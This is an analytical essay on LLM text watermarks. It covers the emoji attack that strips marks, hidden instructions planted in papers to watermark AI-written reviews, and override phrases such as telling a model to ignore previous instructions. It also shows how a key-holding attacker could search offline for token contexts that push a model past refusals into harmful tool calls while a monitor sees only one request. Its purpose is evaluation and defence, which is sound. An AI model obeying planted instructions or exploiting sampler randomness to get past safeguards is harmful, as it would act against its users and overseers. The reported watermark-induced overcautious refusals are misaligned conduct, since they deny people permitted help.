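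*Mark My Words* (2023), a benchmark of watermarks, does not test the emoji attack but describes it as defeating every scheme whose randomness depends on the preceding text. *A Survey of Text Watermarking in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) also states that the attack would remove such marks completely if the model follows the instruction. Both conclusions are inferred from how the attack works.

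Liu, Cong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of such an instruction in *On Evaluating The Performance of Watermarked Machine-Generated Texts Under Adversarial Attacks*. They gave 296 requests for book reports, stories and fake news to Llama-2-7B-chat, added a sentence asking for two "@" signs after each word, and deleted the signs from the answers. Of the twelve attacks they tested against the red-green list, this was among the four most effective, along with typing errors, random token edits, and translation into another language and back.

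The summary figures from Liu, Cong and colleagues make the emoji request look less effective than it was. Their "robustness score" averages text quality and the detection rate, so a watermark that is never detected still scores 0.4 if the text quality is 0.8. They also average the emoji request with an unrelated attack, in which someone trains a copy of the model on the original model's output. The detector still found the red-green mark in more than 65% of the copy's answers. They conclude that attacks on finished text are more practical because such attacks don't require changing the model's weights, but the emoji request doesn't require that either.

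That study did not test SynthID-Text. Li and colleagues did, but they attacked only finished passages. The emoji attack is therefore untested on the watermarks now in Gemini and Claude. It would probably work if the model complied, because deleting the symbols changes the contexts whatever the model. It is less certain that a current model would keep up the pattern throughout a long answer, and any stretch where it omits the symbols would keep its mark.

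Recent papers use the same name for a different attack, which can be misleading. *RMCW* (2026), which proposes a watermark designed to survive deletions, includes an "emoji attack" that inserts an emoji after every word of a finished passage and leaves it there. A provider could undo that attack by deleting the emoji before scoring the text, which restores the original contexts. Goodside's version instead weakens the watermark when the emoji are deleted.

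To undo Goodside's version, the provider would have to guess the symbol, put it back and score the text again. Each guess adds a chance of a false alarm. At the z > 4 threshold, trying 1,000 different symbols could raise a human-written text's chance of being flagged from 0.003% to as much as 3%. A simpler fix may be for both the sampler and the detector to skip emoji and punctuation when they compute seeds. The user could then ask for ordinary words, but those are harder to delete cleanly.

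A watermark with no seeding context avoids the problem. Unigram's green list never changes, so a word keeps its colour whatever the user deletes around it. *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (2023), which introduced Unigram, also considers harder versions of the attack, in which the model inserts a changing sequence of tokens or swaps every token for another according to a secret codebook. The codebook version would be difficult for the model, which would have to write text unlike anything it learned from. Unigram's drawback is that a single fixed list is the easiest kind for an outsider to learn.

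Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest training models to refuse such requests, and *Mark My Words* mentions filtering prompts. Either might stop the standard emoji request, but users could ask for many other reversible changes, some of which have innocent uses.

Inserting symbols is a serious attack when the attacker controls the prompt. It requires only an ordinary account, and one search-and-replace removes the symbols afterward. If the model writes as well with the symbols as without them, the text's quality doesn't suffer. Rewriting the text with a second model is about as easy, but it changes the wording and may introduce errors. The attack is much weaker when the attacker can only plant the instruction in a web page, because the person who receives the answer would see the symbols, and if they left them in, the contexts would still match those used during generation.

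### Hidden instructions that create a mark

Instructions can also add a watermark. A conference organiser who wants to know whether reviewers are using AI can't change their model's sampler, but can change the paper they receive. *In-Context Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposed hiding an instruction in the paper, for example in white text on a white page. If a reviewer gives the file to a model and asks for a review, the model reads the instruction and leaves a pattern in its answer. This is a prompt injection, which is usually an attacker's technique, but here the organiser uses it to detect reviewers who are trying to hide their use of AI.

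The tests covered four patterns, using papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The detectors for initials and listed words count matches and compute a z-score, much as a red-green detector does. The table gives the share of AI reviews detected at a 1% false positive rate. Each test used 500 marked and 500 human texts, each 300 words long.

| Pattern | What the hidden instruction asks for | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | o3-mini, after ChatGPT rewrites the review |
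|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicode | An invisible space character after every word | 71.4% | 100% | 1.0% |
| Initials | More words that begin with letters from a chosen half of the alphabet | 0.6% | 91.0% | 10.6% |
| Lexical | Words from a supplied list | 5.4% | 97.4% | 55.8% |
| Acrostics | Sentences whose first letters follow a secret string | 0.2% | 98.2% | 44.8% |

GPT-4o-mini's reviews carried effectively no mark for initials and acrostics because the model ignored the instruction. The detector flagged them less often than the 1% expected for human text. Quality grades from a separate test, which placed the instruction openly in the system prompt, are consistent with this explanation. GPT-4o-mini's answers scored 4.98 out of 5 with and without the initials instruction. The stronger o3-mini followed the instruction, and its grade fell from 4.99 to 4.28, mainly because its writing became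 less clear. The other three patterns lowered o3-mini's grade by only about 0.2 points.

If the reviewer removes the hidden instruction before giving the paper to a model, the review won't carry the mark, whichever model writes it, because the model never receives the pattern. Liu, Zhao and colleagues leave this case to future work, although it takes the least effort of any attack on their scheme. A reviewer who suspects hidden text can copy out only the visible text without lowering the quality of the review.

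They did test a reviewer who suspects a mark but doesn't know its form. They asked a language model to judge whether each review had a watermark and then to rewrite it. The model suspected between 36% and 78% of the marked texts, depending on the pattern. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often it would have suspected unmarked texts. After rewriting, the detector could still usually tell marked text from human text, except with the Unicode pattern, which rewriting erased.

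Another kind of hidden instruction tells the model to include a specific phrase. In *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) instructed the model to begin its review by citing a nonexistent paper with a random surname and year. When they hid the instruction as white text in 100 ICLR papers, the citation appeared in 98.6% of reviews on average across models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. More than 94% of marked reviews kept their mark after another model rewrote them.

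This design gives an unusually firm limit on false accusations. For each review, the organiser randomly picks one of 109,989 possible citations, made by combining 9,999 surnames with 11 years. A human reviewer who doesn't know the choice has at most a 1 in 109,989 chance of opening with the right citation, whatever their writing style. Even if 10,000 human reviewers all opened with a citation from the list, the chance of falsely flagging at least one of them would be at most about 9%. Ordinary corrections for testing many reviews at once would be too strict to flag any review here, so Rao and colleagues developed a test that accounts for how often the candidate citations appear. It produced no false positives on more than 10,000 reviews.

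The whole mark is one phrase, so a reviewer who reads the review and checks the first citation can delete it in seconds. How the organiser hides the instruction also matters. When Rao and colleagues wrote it in small French text, only 34% to 40% of reviews came close (80% similarity) to the set English phrase they should have opened with.

In *SemTrace*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) instead spread the mark over the content of the review. They choose 12 pairs of true facts from the paper under review, and a secret code picks one fact from each pair. The hidden instruction is to mention the chosen facts at set places in the review. A second model then checks which facts the review supports. It found a clear choice for about 11 of the 12 pairs in marked reviews, but for fewer than two in unmarked ones.

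At a threshold that flagged no unmarked reviews, the detector found 100% of the marked reviews of papers from one conference and 98% from another. After a neutral rewrite, detection fell to 68% and 92%. Oddly, a rewrite by a model told there might be a watermark lowered detection less, to 98% and 94%. But that model didn't have the paper under review, which a real reviewer always has. Zhang and colleagues also used a single model, set the threshold on the same reviews they tested, and fixed the layout of each review in advance. A reviewer who asks for a different layout might disrupt the pattern without knowing it exists.

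In all three studies, the mark works only if the model obeys instructions in a document that its user didn't write. Liu, Zhao and colleagues expect such marks to improve as models get better at following instructions. However, developers also train models to ignore instructions planted in documents, and if that training succeeds, the mark won't appear. Rates measured on GPT-4o-mini or o3-mini are therefore weak evidence of how a model released in 2026 would behave.

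Hidden marks might also interfere with the provider's own watermark. The Unicode pattern puts an invisible character after every word, and Liu, Zhao and colleagues note that moving text between platforms may delete these characters. Deleting them would affect a sampler's watermark in the same way as an emoji attack, though neither the organiser nor the reviewer intended one. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend deleting invisible characters before detection, to defeat people who insert them into finished text. Their advice is sound only if the sampler also skips these characters when it computes its seeds.

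### When an attack seems to improve detection

*Watermarking Language Models through Language Models* (Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong, 2024) reports a test in which users try to get a model to drop its watermark. In the system tested, which uses no secret key, one language model reads the user's question and writes a watermarking instruction to suit it. A second model answers the question while following that instruction. A third, trained on examples of marked and unmarked answers, decides whether an answer has the watermark.

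The mark can be very faint. In the paper's example, the question is about genetic algorithms and the instruction asks the model to use the terms "selection", "mutation", "crossover" and "fitness function", but the unmarked answer also contains all four. The detector must therefore rely on other differences in style, which makes it sensitive to anything unusual in a text.

Dasgupta and colleagues attacked the watermark with three phrases, telling the model not to generate a watermark, to ignore its previous system instructions, or to respond plainly. They tested each phrase with 300 prompts on Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. Detection accuracy was between 98.3% and 100%. Without an attack, when each model wrote its own watermarking instructions, accuracy was 89% to 97% across runs for Mistral and 93% for Llama 3.

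Dasgupta and colleagues say the increase occurs because the added phrases move the text further from ordinary unmarked writing, which makes it easier to classify. That may well be true, but it undermines their conclusion that the watermark is robust, because the detector would be responding to the attack phrases rather than the watermark.

The paper also gives two incompatible descriptions of the procedure. In one, the researchers added each phrase to the user's prompt; in the other, they added it to answers the model had already written. In the second case, the attack couldn't have worked, because the model had finished before the phrase was added. The detector would have received a marked answer followed by a sentence such as "Do not generate any watermark", which hardly ever appears in an unmarked answer.

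Even the first procedure may have been a weak attack. In the paper's notation, the watermarking instruction comes after the user's prompt, so a user's request to ignore "previous" instructions would come before the instruction it is meant to cancel.

The test lacks a set of unmarked answers with the same phrases added. Suppose a detector flags 90 of 100 marked answers and 10 of 100 unmarked ones. After someone adds an attack phrase to all 200, it flags 99 of the marked answers and 95 of the unmarked ones. Detection of marked answers has risen, but the detector now barely distinguishes them from unmarked ones.

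The published percentages suggest that the test may have included some unmarked answers. No whole number out of 300 gives an accuracy of 99.17%, but 595 out of 600 does, and those 600 could be 300 marked and 300 unmarked answers. If only the marked answers had the phrase attached, the detector could have separated the two groups by the phrase alone.

This attack is worth testing because it takes only one typed sentence and no special access, and a plainer answer may be just as useful to the user. An evaluator should run the same prompts with and without that sentence, generating new answers both with and without the watermarking instruction. The detector should receive only the answers, and the evaluator should report missed marks and false alarms separately. A model with a watermark in its sampler is a good control, because asking it not to watermark the answer should leave the mark about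 as strong as before.

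## Testing whether injected text can exploit the watermark's randomness

An instruction in the prompt changes the model's probabilities, but an attacker may also be able to influence the sampler's seed, which depends partly on the preceding tokens. In principle, an attacker who plants text in a web page could choose words that make the sampler pick an unlikely token, such as one that begins a harmful tool call where the model would almost always refuse.

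Anthropic compares its watermark to a board game in which the players take their rolls from the digits of pi instead of a die. A player who knew the digits and could choose where to start reading could pick a winning roll every time, but choosing the start would not help a player who didn't know them. In a watermark, the preceding tokens set the starting point and the key determines the digits.

### How far injected tokens reach

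In its developers' experiments, SynthID-Text seeded the choice of each token with the four tokens before it. If an attacker chose the last four tokens of a prompt, those tokens would seed the model's first choice. The last three of them and the model's first token would seed the second choice. From the fifth choice on, only the model's own tokens would be used.

An attacker rarely gets even that much from a deployed chat model. The provider's template adds markers after the user's message, and an injected web page usually sits further back in the prompt. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, so a decision to call a tool may come hundreds of tokens after the prompt ends. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, developers can't turn this reasoning off in Fable 5.1.

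The attacker still has two indirect routes. If the model copies a phrase from the injected page, such as a file name, that phrase seeds the choice of the next token wherever it falls in the answer. Any change to the page may lead the model to word its answer differently, which changes the later contexts. The attacker would have to run the model to predict those contexts.

### Guessing without the key

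The attacker's gain follows from the definitions of the schemes, without any experiment. Let p be the probability that the model makes the choice the attacker wants, and assume that this choice depends on one token. Under a distortion-free watermark, each new seeding context gives the wanted token a chance of p to win, averaged over keys. An attacker without the key can't tell which contexts are favourable. The chance that at least one of N different contexts succeeds is therefore

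1 − (1 − p)^N

which is the same as for N independent samples from a model without a watermark. With p = 0.001 and N = 1,000, it is 63%. The watermark has given the attacker nothing extra.

The watermark may even make the attack harder. Against an unmarked model, an attacker can send the same request a thousand times and get a thousand independent draws. Under Gumbel-max sampling with one key, the same context and probabilities always produce the same token, so repeating the request gives the attacker no new draws. To get a different result, the attacker has to vary the tokens in the seeding context. Changes elsewhere in the page help only if they alter the probabilities or the words that come before the decision.

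But the same property makes a success repeatable. An attacker could try a thousand wordings from their own account, find one that works, and plant it where someone else's model will read it. Without a watermark, that wording would succeed against the second person only 0.1% of the time, but under Gumbel-max sampling it would succeed every time if the key, the seeding context and the probabilities were the same. If the second person's documents halved p, about half of the successful wordings would still work.

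This makes it important to know whether all users share a key. Anthropic states that the watermark and its key contain nothing that identifies a user, organisation or chat. This is consistent with a shared key but doesn't confirm one. With a shared key, the provider could still see the thousand trials, but they would come from an account with no visible connection to the victim.

### Searching with the key

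An attacker who has the key and the model's probabilities can do the search offline. For each candidate wording, they compute the seed, look up the pseudorandom values and check which token would win. With p = 0.001, they need to check about 1,000 contexts on average, which takes a computer very little time once it has the probabilities. They then send the wording that works.

The provider sees one request instead of a thousand. A monitor with a 1% chance of flagging each attempt would almost certainly flag at least one of 1,000 independent attempts, but would have only a 1% chance of flagging the single prepared request.

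An attacker may need only the key to exploit Gumbel-max sampling. The wanted token wins if its u is close enough to 1, which usually means about 0.999 or higher when the token's probability p is 0.001. An attacker who doesn't know the exact probabilities can search for a context that gives the token a far higher u than necessary. Thirty-two interchangeable words at each of four positions make about a million contexts, and the highest u among them should be about 0.999999. The wanted token would then win about 99.9% of the time, provided that p stayed near 0.001 in that context.

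Other schemes leave part of the token choice to chance. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* notes that SynthID-Text draws candidates and breaks ties at random. Even so, 30 rounds leave little to chance when only two tokens are plausible.

Suppose a wanted token has a probability of 0.1% and a refusal token has the other 99.9%. On average, a quarter of the rounds favour the wanted token, a quarter favour the refusal, and the rest are ties. A favourable round nearly doubles a small probability, while an unfavourable one squares it, reducing 0.1% to 0.0001%. Ten favourable rounds with no unfavourable ones raise the wanted token's probability to 64%, and twelve raise it to 98%. Increases this large happen in few contexts, because the average probability over all contexts must stay at 0.1%.

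The table compares three schemes on this two-token choice, assuming that the attacker has the key and looks for the best context.

| Scheme | What the key leaves to chance | Best result for the 0.1% token | How common such contexts are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | Nothing | It always wins | About 1 in 1,000 |
| SynthID-Text, pairs, 30 rounds | The candidates and the tie-breaks | It wins more than half the time | Roughly 1 in 1,000 |
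| Red-green list, δ = 2, half green | The final draw | It wins 0.7% of the time | About 1 in 4 |

A red-green key is much less useful for this attack, even though the red-green scheme distorts the text more. The scheme can multiply the target token's odds by at most e^δ, or 7.4, so even in the best context the attacker would need about 94 attempts for a 50% chance of success.

OpenAI's textGrain should fall in between, depending on its entropy budget. If Meta's TextSeal picked one of its two keys at random for each token, a context favourable under only one key would work about half the time.

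An offline search also has to predict the deployed model accurately. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues found that when they regenerated an output with the same sampling seed, more than 98% of the tokens matched. The remaining mismatch would barely affect an attack that depends on one token. But if an attack depended on 20 tokens in a row, each with an independent 98% chance of matching, all 20 would match only 67% of the time. An outsider would usually predict less accurately, because they don't know the provider's system prompt or the rest of the victim's conversation. For a closed model, they also lack the weights, which they would need to predict a decision deep in the answer.

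### What Anthropic's injection tests measured

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 were the first Claude models to launch with the text watermark, according to Digital Citizen's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 Add Invisible Watermarks*, so their system card is a natural place to report a test of this attack. The card's contents list has no heading on watermarking, and its prompt-injection chapter reports no test in which attackers chose text to exploit the sampler. The chapter also doesn't state whether the watermark was on. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reviews the next version's card under 37 headings, none of which mentions a watermark. On this evidence, the attack has no measured success rate on Claude.

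The card's ordinary injection tests still help, because they give realistic values for p and measure what some of the safeguards catch. One test used a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that runs contests in attacking AI models. The benchmark contains 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios, such as trying to make the model leak private data, destroy files or move money. Against Fable 5.1, an attacker's chance of success was 0.1% with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen.

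Those figures are close to what independent attempts would give. Five of the 7,124 underlying runs succeeded, or 0.07%, and at that rate the formula gives 0.7% for ten attempts, 1.0% for fifteen and 50% for 1,000. But five successes are too few to show whether the chance is similar in every scenario, and most of the successful attacks came from scenarios in which the model operated a graphical interface.

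Anthropic also tested attackers who had refined their methods on the same scenarios or on earlier Claude models. The probes in these tests inspected what a tool returned, such as the text of a file, before the model acted on it. In the browser test, a classifier also checked the model's tool calls and blocked dangerous ones.

| Setting | Attempts | Success without these safeguards | Success with them |
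|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios | 2.05%, 18 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 56.87%, 38 scenarios | 12.80%, 36 scenarios |
| Graphical interface | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07%, 2 scenarios | 0.07%, 2 scenarios |
| Browser | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | 2.64%, 10 scenarios | 0%, no scenarios |

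The original coding attacker's results show why an average p can mislead. If every attempt had a 2.05% chance of getting past the probes, 200 attempts would succeed at least once in about 39 of the 40 scenarios. The attacker succeeded in only 18, so the chance must have been much higher in some scenarios than in others. An average p of 0.001 could likewise include many scenarios in which a thousand attempts would all fail. The key wouldn't help in those scenarios either, because no seed can select a token whose probability is zero.

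In both coding tests, every successful attack was against an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which takes over when a safety classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 itself answered 369 requests in the original test and 2,826 in the stronger one, and no attack succeeded on any of them. An evaluator of a watermark attack should record which model wrote each answer, because the older model may use a different key, and a search prepared for one key would be useless against another.

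Anthropic calls the threat model in the coding and graphical-interface tests deliberately permissive. Real attackers usually don't know the target's exact setup, and repeated attempts make detection more likely, though the chapter gives no figure for this. An offline search would remove much of this protection, because the repeated attempts would happen on the attacker's own computer. Probes and tool-call classifiers would still help, because they check the injected text and the resulting action, and a favorable seed makes neither look less suspicious.

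### A test on a replica

An evaluator could measure the attack on an open model, using a replica of the watermark and their own key. They would first estimate p without a watermark, which takes many runs when p is small. For example, 3,000 runs with no successes would only rule out rates above about 0.1%.

The evaluator would then turn the watermark on and run three versions of the attack. In the first, the attacker doesn't have the key and varies the injected text at random. In the second, the attacker uses the key to search offline and sends only the best wording. The third sends that same wording to a model that uses a different key. This control is essential because a search through thousands of wordings may find one that is just more persuasive. If the chosen wording succeeds 80% of the time under the original key and 0.1% under the other, the attacker has exploited the watermark, whereas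 an 80% success rate under both keys indicates an ordinary prompt injection.

Averaging the control over several keys would also separate this attack from the watermark's ordinary effects. Lasso Security's *The Provenance Tax* reports that SynthID-Text changed some models' refusals and tool calls without any attack on its randomness. The model should run with its real chat template and its usual reasoning, since either can push the attacker's tokens out of the seeding context. The result should include the number of live requests, because the attack's main advantage is needing so few.

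### Keeping and changing the key

The main defence is to keep the key secret, because an attacker without it is no better at finding a first success than someone sampling an unmarked model. *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) explains why AI companies tightly control their keys and detectors. Both the sampler and the detector need the key, and the sampler needs it wherever the model runs, including on other companies' clouds. A provider can let others check text without giving them the key by hosting the detector itself, but a downloadable detector would have to contain the key.

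The key must also be long enough to resist guessing. Anyone who knows the scheme and has a marked passage can score the passage against possible keys until one gives an unusually strong result. An ordinary graphics processor can try all of the roughly 4.3 billion values of a 32-bit key, but a 128-bit key has too many values for anyone to search.

Even if the key is long, an attacker can approximate the pattern through watermark stealing, which *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024) describes. The attacker could then use this approximation to favour promising contexts, although the search would be less accurate than with the key itself.

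Changing the key regularly, called key rotation, limits how long an attacker can use a leaked key or a wording that they found to work by trial and error. But it also makes false alarms more likely. A passage doesn't show when the model wrote it, so the detector must try every key that might apply, and each one adds a chance of a false alarm. If the provider changed keys monthly and the detector had a 1% false positive rate for each key, about 11% of human-written texts would match at least one of a year's twelve keys.

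The provider can keep the total false positive rate at 1% by raising the threshold. For a red-green list with monthly keys, the required z rises from 2.33 to about 3.14. A text with 70% green tokens then needs about 62 tokens on average to reach the threshold, up from about 34. With daily keys, it would need about 102. Long passages therefore remain detectable under rotation, but short ones become harder to detect. Using separate keys for each model has a similar effect. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* describes how developers configure the watermark for each model. Ten models with monthly keys would give the detector 120 keys to try for one year.

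Anthropic doesn't mention key rotation in its explanation of its watermark. A provider that rotates its keys must also protect the retired ones. They no longer help anyone steer the live model, but a forger could use them to produce text that appears to date from an earlier month.

### Reducing the attacker's control of the seed

Repeated context masking, which SynthID-Text uses to prevent loops, partly protects against this. If the list of used contexts covers only one response, an attacker can find a winning context in one conversation and use it in another. A list that covered many users' responses would stop some of this reuse but would weaken the watermark. Masking does not stop an attacker who has searched offline, because that attacker needs the context to work only once.

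A provider could extend the idea by adding every four-token sequence in the prompt to the list. A phrase the model copied from a web page would then no longer seed a watermarked choice. Summaries and translations would lose little of their watermark unless they repeated long stretches of the source. The sampler could also leave the first four tokens of each answer unmarked, so that text in the prompt never directly entered a seeding context. Those four tokens would be 2% of a 200-token answer.

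An attacker would most want to control tool calls, which contribute little to the watermark in prose. The sampler could draw their tokens with ordinary randomness instead of the watermark's, including the token that determines whether to call a tool. That decision may be hard to isolate, because the model's reasoning often determines the action before the call begins.

Ordinary sampling settings may also help. If a refusal has a probability of 99.9%, a top-p setting of 0.95 removes the 0.1% alternative before the sampler uses the key, so no choice of context can bring it back. An attacker would first have to make the unwanted action reasonably likely by other means, and then an ordinary injection would often succeed without exploiting the watermark.

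A more thorough change would be to stop deriving the seed from the text. Cloudflare describes a framework that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn published in 2024. The operator supplies the randomness, and the detector later recovers an approximation of it from the output. It uses error-correcting codes, which keep a message readable even after some of it has changed. Injected text could still alter the model's probabilities, but it couldn't determine the random values.

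## Measuring whether a watermark makes prompt injection more effective

Most people who plant instructions in a web page won't know or care whether the model that reads it is watermarked. The watermark may still change how often their injections succeed, because its key replaces some of the randomness that determines whether the model refuses or answers. An evaluator can measure this effect by running the same ordinary injections on a model with and without the watermark.

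### How one key can move many refusals

Averaged over keys, a distortion-free watermark leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so it can't raise the average success rate of prompt injections. But a provider uses one key, and injections may succeed more often with that key than without a watermark.

Refusals tend to begin with similar words. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (Verma, Phan and Trivedi, 2025) includes pairs of answers from a small Llama model. Several refusals open with "I can't" or "I cannot", while the harmful answers open in other ways, such as "This tutorial". A chat template usually ends with the same few tokens before every reply. If those tokens seed the choice of the first word, the key gives each possible opening word scores that don't change with the prompt.

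Suppose an injection gives a model a 30% chance of opening with "Sure" and a 70% chance of opening with "I", as in "I can't". Under roughly nine keys in ten, SynthID-Text's 30 tournament rounds would push the chance of "Sure" below 5% or above 95%, although the average over all keys would still be 30%. Under a key that favours "Sure", this injection would nearly always produce the opening the attacker wants, and so would any other injection with similar probabilities before watermarking.

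The first word of a real reply doesn't always show whether the model complied. A model can write "Sure" and then refuse, and a model that reasons before answering begins with its reasoning. Still, testing a thousand prompts under one key doesn't give a thousand independent tests of the watermark, because the key may bias many of the replies in the same direction.

A red-green list lacks the guarantee and can help attackers even when results are averaged over keys. Suppose the model opens with an unwanted word with probability 0.1% and with a refusal with probability 99.9%, and the watermark uses a bias of δ = 2 with a quarter of the vocabulary green. The unwanted word's probability rises to 0.73% when only that word is green, but can fall by at most 0.1 percentage points when only the refusal is green. Its average over keys therefore roughly doubles, to 0.2%.

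### A paired experiment

The obvious measure is the decision change rate, the share of prompts on which the model's decision differs between the marked and unmarked runs. It includes changes that cancel out in the overall compliance rate. Suppose a model complies with 200 of 1,000 injections with the mark and 200 without it, but only 100 of these injections succeed in both runs. The compliance rate is 20% in both runs, but the decision changed on 200 prompts, 100 in each direction.

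That 20% may mean nothing, because a model without a watermark also changes its mind. If a model complies with a prompt with probability p, two independent runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). Were p equal to 20% for every prompt, two unmarked runs would disagree on 32% of them. The evaluator therefore needs repeated runs in each setting:

1. Collect unwanted tasks, and prepare each one with and without an injection. Add harmless requests, to catch a model that has only become more cautious.
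2. Run every prompt several times without the mark, with fresh random numbers each time.
3. Do the same with the mark on, under each of perhaps 20 keys.
4. Have a grader who doesn't know the setting record whether the model complied, refused or called a tool.

Let m be the chance of compliance with the mark under one key. A marked and an unmarked run disagree with probability p(1 − m) + m(1 − p). Two marked runs disagree with probability 2m(1 − m). Subtracting the average disagreement within the two settings from the disagreement between them leaves

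(m − p)²

which is zero only if the mark made no difference to that prompt. With p = 0.3 and m = 0.95, the marked and unmarked runs disagree 68% of the time, two unmarked runs 42% and two marked runs 9.5%. The result is 0.68 − 0.2575 = 0.4225, or 0.65². Comparing the 68% with the unmarked 42% alone is less reliable. At p = 0.5, a key that made the model comply every time would leave the marked and unmarked runs disagreeing on half the prompts, exactly as two unmarked runs do.

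The squared difference gives the size of the effect but not its direction. To find out whether the watermark helps attackers, the evaluator averages m − p over the prompts for each key and compares the averages across keys. If they scatter evenly around zero, the effect depends on which key the provider picked. If most are above zero, the scheme itself makes the model more compliant.

Runs without an injection matter too, because the watermark might raise compliance with harmful requests generally. Suppose an injection raises compliance from 2% to 14% on the unmarked model and from 3% to 26% on the marked one. The injection adds 12 percentage points without the watermark and 23 with it, so in this example the watermark makes the injection itself more effective.

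### What Lasso Security measured

In September 2026 Andrea Siposova of Lasso Security published the study that brought this question to public attention. She tested SynthID-Text in its non-distorting setting and named the resulting change in behaviour "sampling drift". Lasso sells protection against prompt injection and tools for securing AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in finding this kind of risk. Le Fil IA's *Les LLM réagissent différemment aux prompts nuisibles* (2026) reports that Siposova also explained the results to Ars Technica, but press coverage does not show that they replicate.

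*Watermarking IA* (Blanco, 2026) lists seven open models: Phi-4, Llama-3.1-8B, Granite-3.2-8B, Qwen3 (4B and 32B) and Gemma 3 (12B and 27B). Lasso's own summary gives the number as six. The study used Hugging Face's public SynthID-Text code unchanged, with 30 tournament layers and a seeding context of four tokens, as in Google's experiments. Siposova generated each answer twice, with and without the watermark, using the same random seed, batch and generation order.

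Blanco reports that, on Gemma-3-27b, the decision change rate rose from 6.0% to 23.5% under prompt injection and compliance with harmful requests rose by up to 12.5 percentage points.

The rise to 23.5% is less alarming than it looks because it could occur without a watermark. An injection makes a model's refusals less certain, so any source of randomness changes more decisions. If an injection raised the chance of compliance on every prompt from about 3% to about 14%, two unmarked runs with different seeds would disagree on 6% of prompts without the injection and 23.5% with it, the same figures as those observed with the watermark.

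Using the same seed doesn't remove this problem. Two unmarked runs with the same seed should give identical answers, so every difference in Siposova's pairs comes from the watermark. But a new seed would also have changed some of those answers, and that wouldn't be a security flaw.

Lasso's comparison with temperature is a partial control. On some models, the watermark changed more decisions than a change of temperature did, which shows that it disturbs the model noticeably. But a modest temperature change with the same seed alters the probabilities only a little and leaves many of the draws unchanged, so it probably changes fewer decisions than a new seed would. Testing whether the watermark's effect is larger than ordinary variation would require comparing unwatermarked runs with different seeds.

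The 12.5-point shift is stronger evidence, since ordinary variation should move about as many prompts towards refusal as towards compliance. If that shift and the 23.5% come from the same run, 18% of prompts went from refusal to compliance and 5.5% went the other way. The reported percentages would all correspond to whole numbers of prompts if there were 200 prompts, in which case the counts were 36 and 11. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 3,000 times. Across 20 such results, chance would produce at least one split this uneven less than 1% of the time.

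So the watermark probably made Gemma more compliant in that test. The result doesn't establish whether SynthID-Text makes models more compliant in general, because the calculation treats the prompts as independent, and a single key may have biased the responses to all of them in the same way. Lasso itself reports that the effect depends on the model and the key. Nová also cautions in *AI watermarky mohou měnit chování chatbotů* that a watermarked model isn't automatically less safe.

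Siposova tested tool calls separately, on part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. This benchmark gives a model a request and a set of functions, then compares the structure of its call with accepted answers. According to Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Lasso*, the runs used temperatures of 0.001, 0.7 and 1.0, and six of the seven models scored lower with the watermark. That count alone is weak evidence, because if each model were equally likely to score higher or lower, six or more of the seven would score lower about 6% of the time.

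Blanco reports that watermarked and unwatermarked runs of Phi-4 disagreed on 16.8% of tool-call decisions. Function names and punctuation are usually easy to predict, so the watermark key has little influence on them. Argument values, such as a search query or an email recipient, are harder to predict, which gives the key more influence. A watermarked agent could therefore call the right function in the correct format but send an email to the wrong person. The benchmark consists of ordinary requests, so these results concern reliability and don't show that a watermark makes a hijacked agent more harmful.

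### Weakened and overcautious refusals

Verma and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) studied two older watermarks, the red-green list and Gumbel-max sampling. They tested whether models refused harmful requests, not whether they followed injections hidden in documents. They took 3,819 harmful prompts from five existing collections, some of which were built to get past a model's safety training. Another 680 prompts only sounded harmful, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. They ran the models at a temperature of 1.0.

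With a watermark, Phi-3-Mini gave fewer unsafe answers, but it also refused many harmless questions. Without the harmless prompts, the drop in unsafe answers would have looked like an improvement.

| Model | Watermark | Refusals of harmless requests | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | Red-green | +14.2% | Fewer |
| Phi-3-Mini | Gumbel-max | +43.5% | Fewer |
| Qwen2-7B | Red-green | −7.0% | +1.2% |
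| Qwen2-7B | Gumbel-max | −9.1% | +3.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B gave more unsafe answers when watermarked, while their refusals of harmless requests barely changed. Verma and colleagues call this loss of caution "guard attenuation" and call excess caution "guard amplification". In some models, the red-green list watermark led to up to 200 more answers that the grader classed as economic harm.

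Among the larger models, Mistral-Small-24B and Gemma-27B gave more unsafe answers under both watermarks, while Qwen2.5-14B became overcautious under the red-green list. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models were less sensitive to the red-green list on safety but more sensitive to Gumbel-max sampling.

Gumbel-max sampling shifted Phi-3-Mini's behavior more than the red-green list did, even though it is a distortion-free scheme. Verma and colleagues explain that the scheme preserves the probabilities but constrains the randomness, which changes the answers the model writes. One key could also push many refusals in the same direction by affecting the choice of the first word.

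They suggest that the models differ because words important to a refusal may fall on the red list more often in some models than in others. But the lists depend on the key as well as the model's vocabulary, so a different key might have made Phi-3-Mini more permissive and Qwen2-7B more cautious. Repeating the test under several keys would show whether "overcautious" describes the model or only that combination of model and key.

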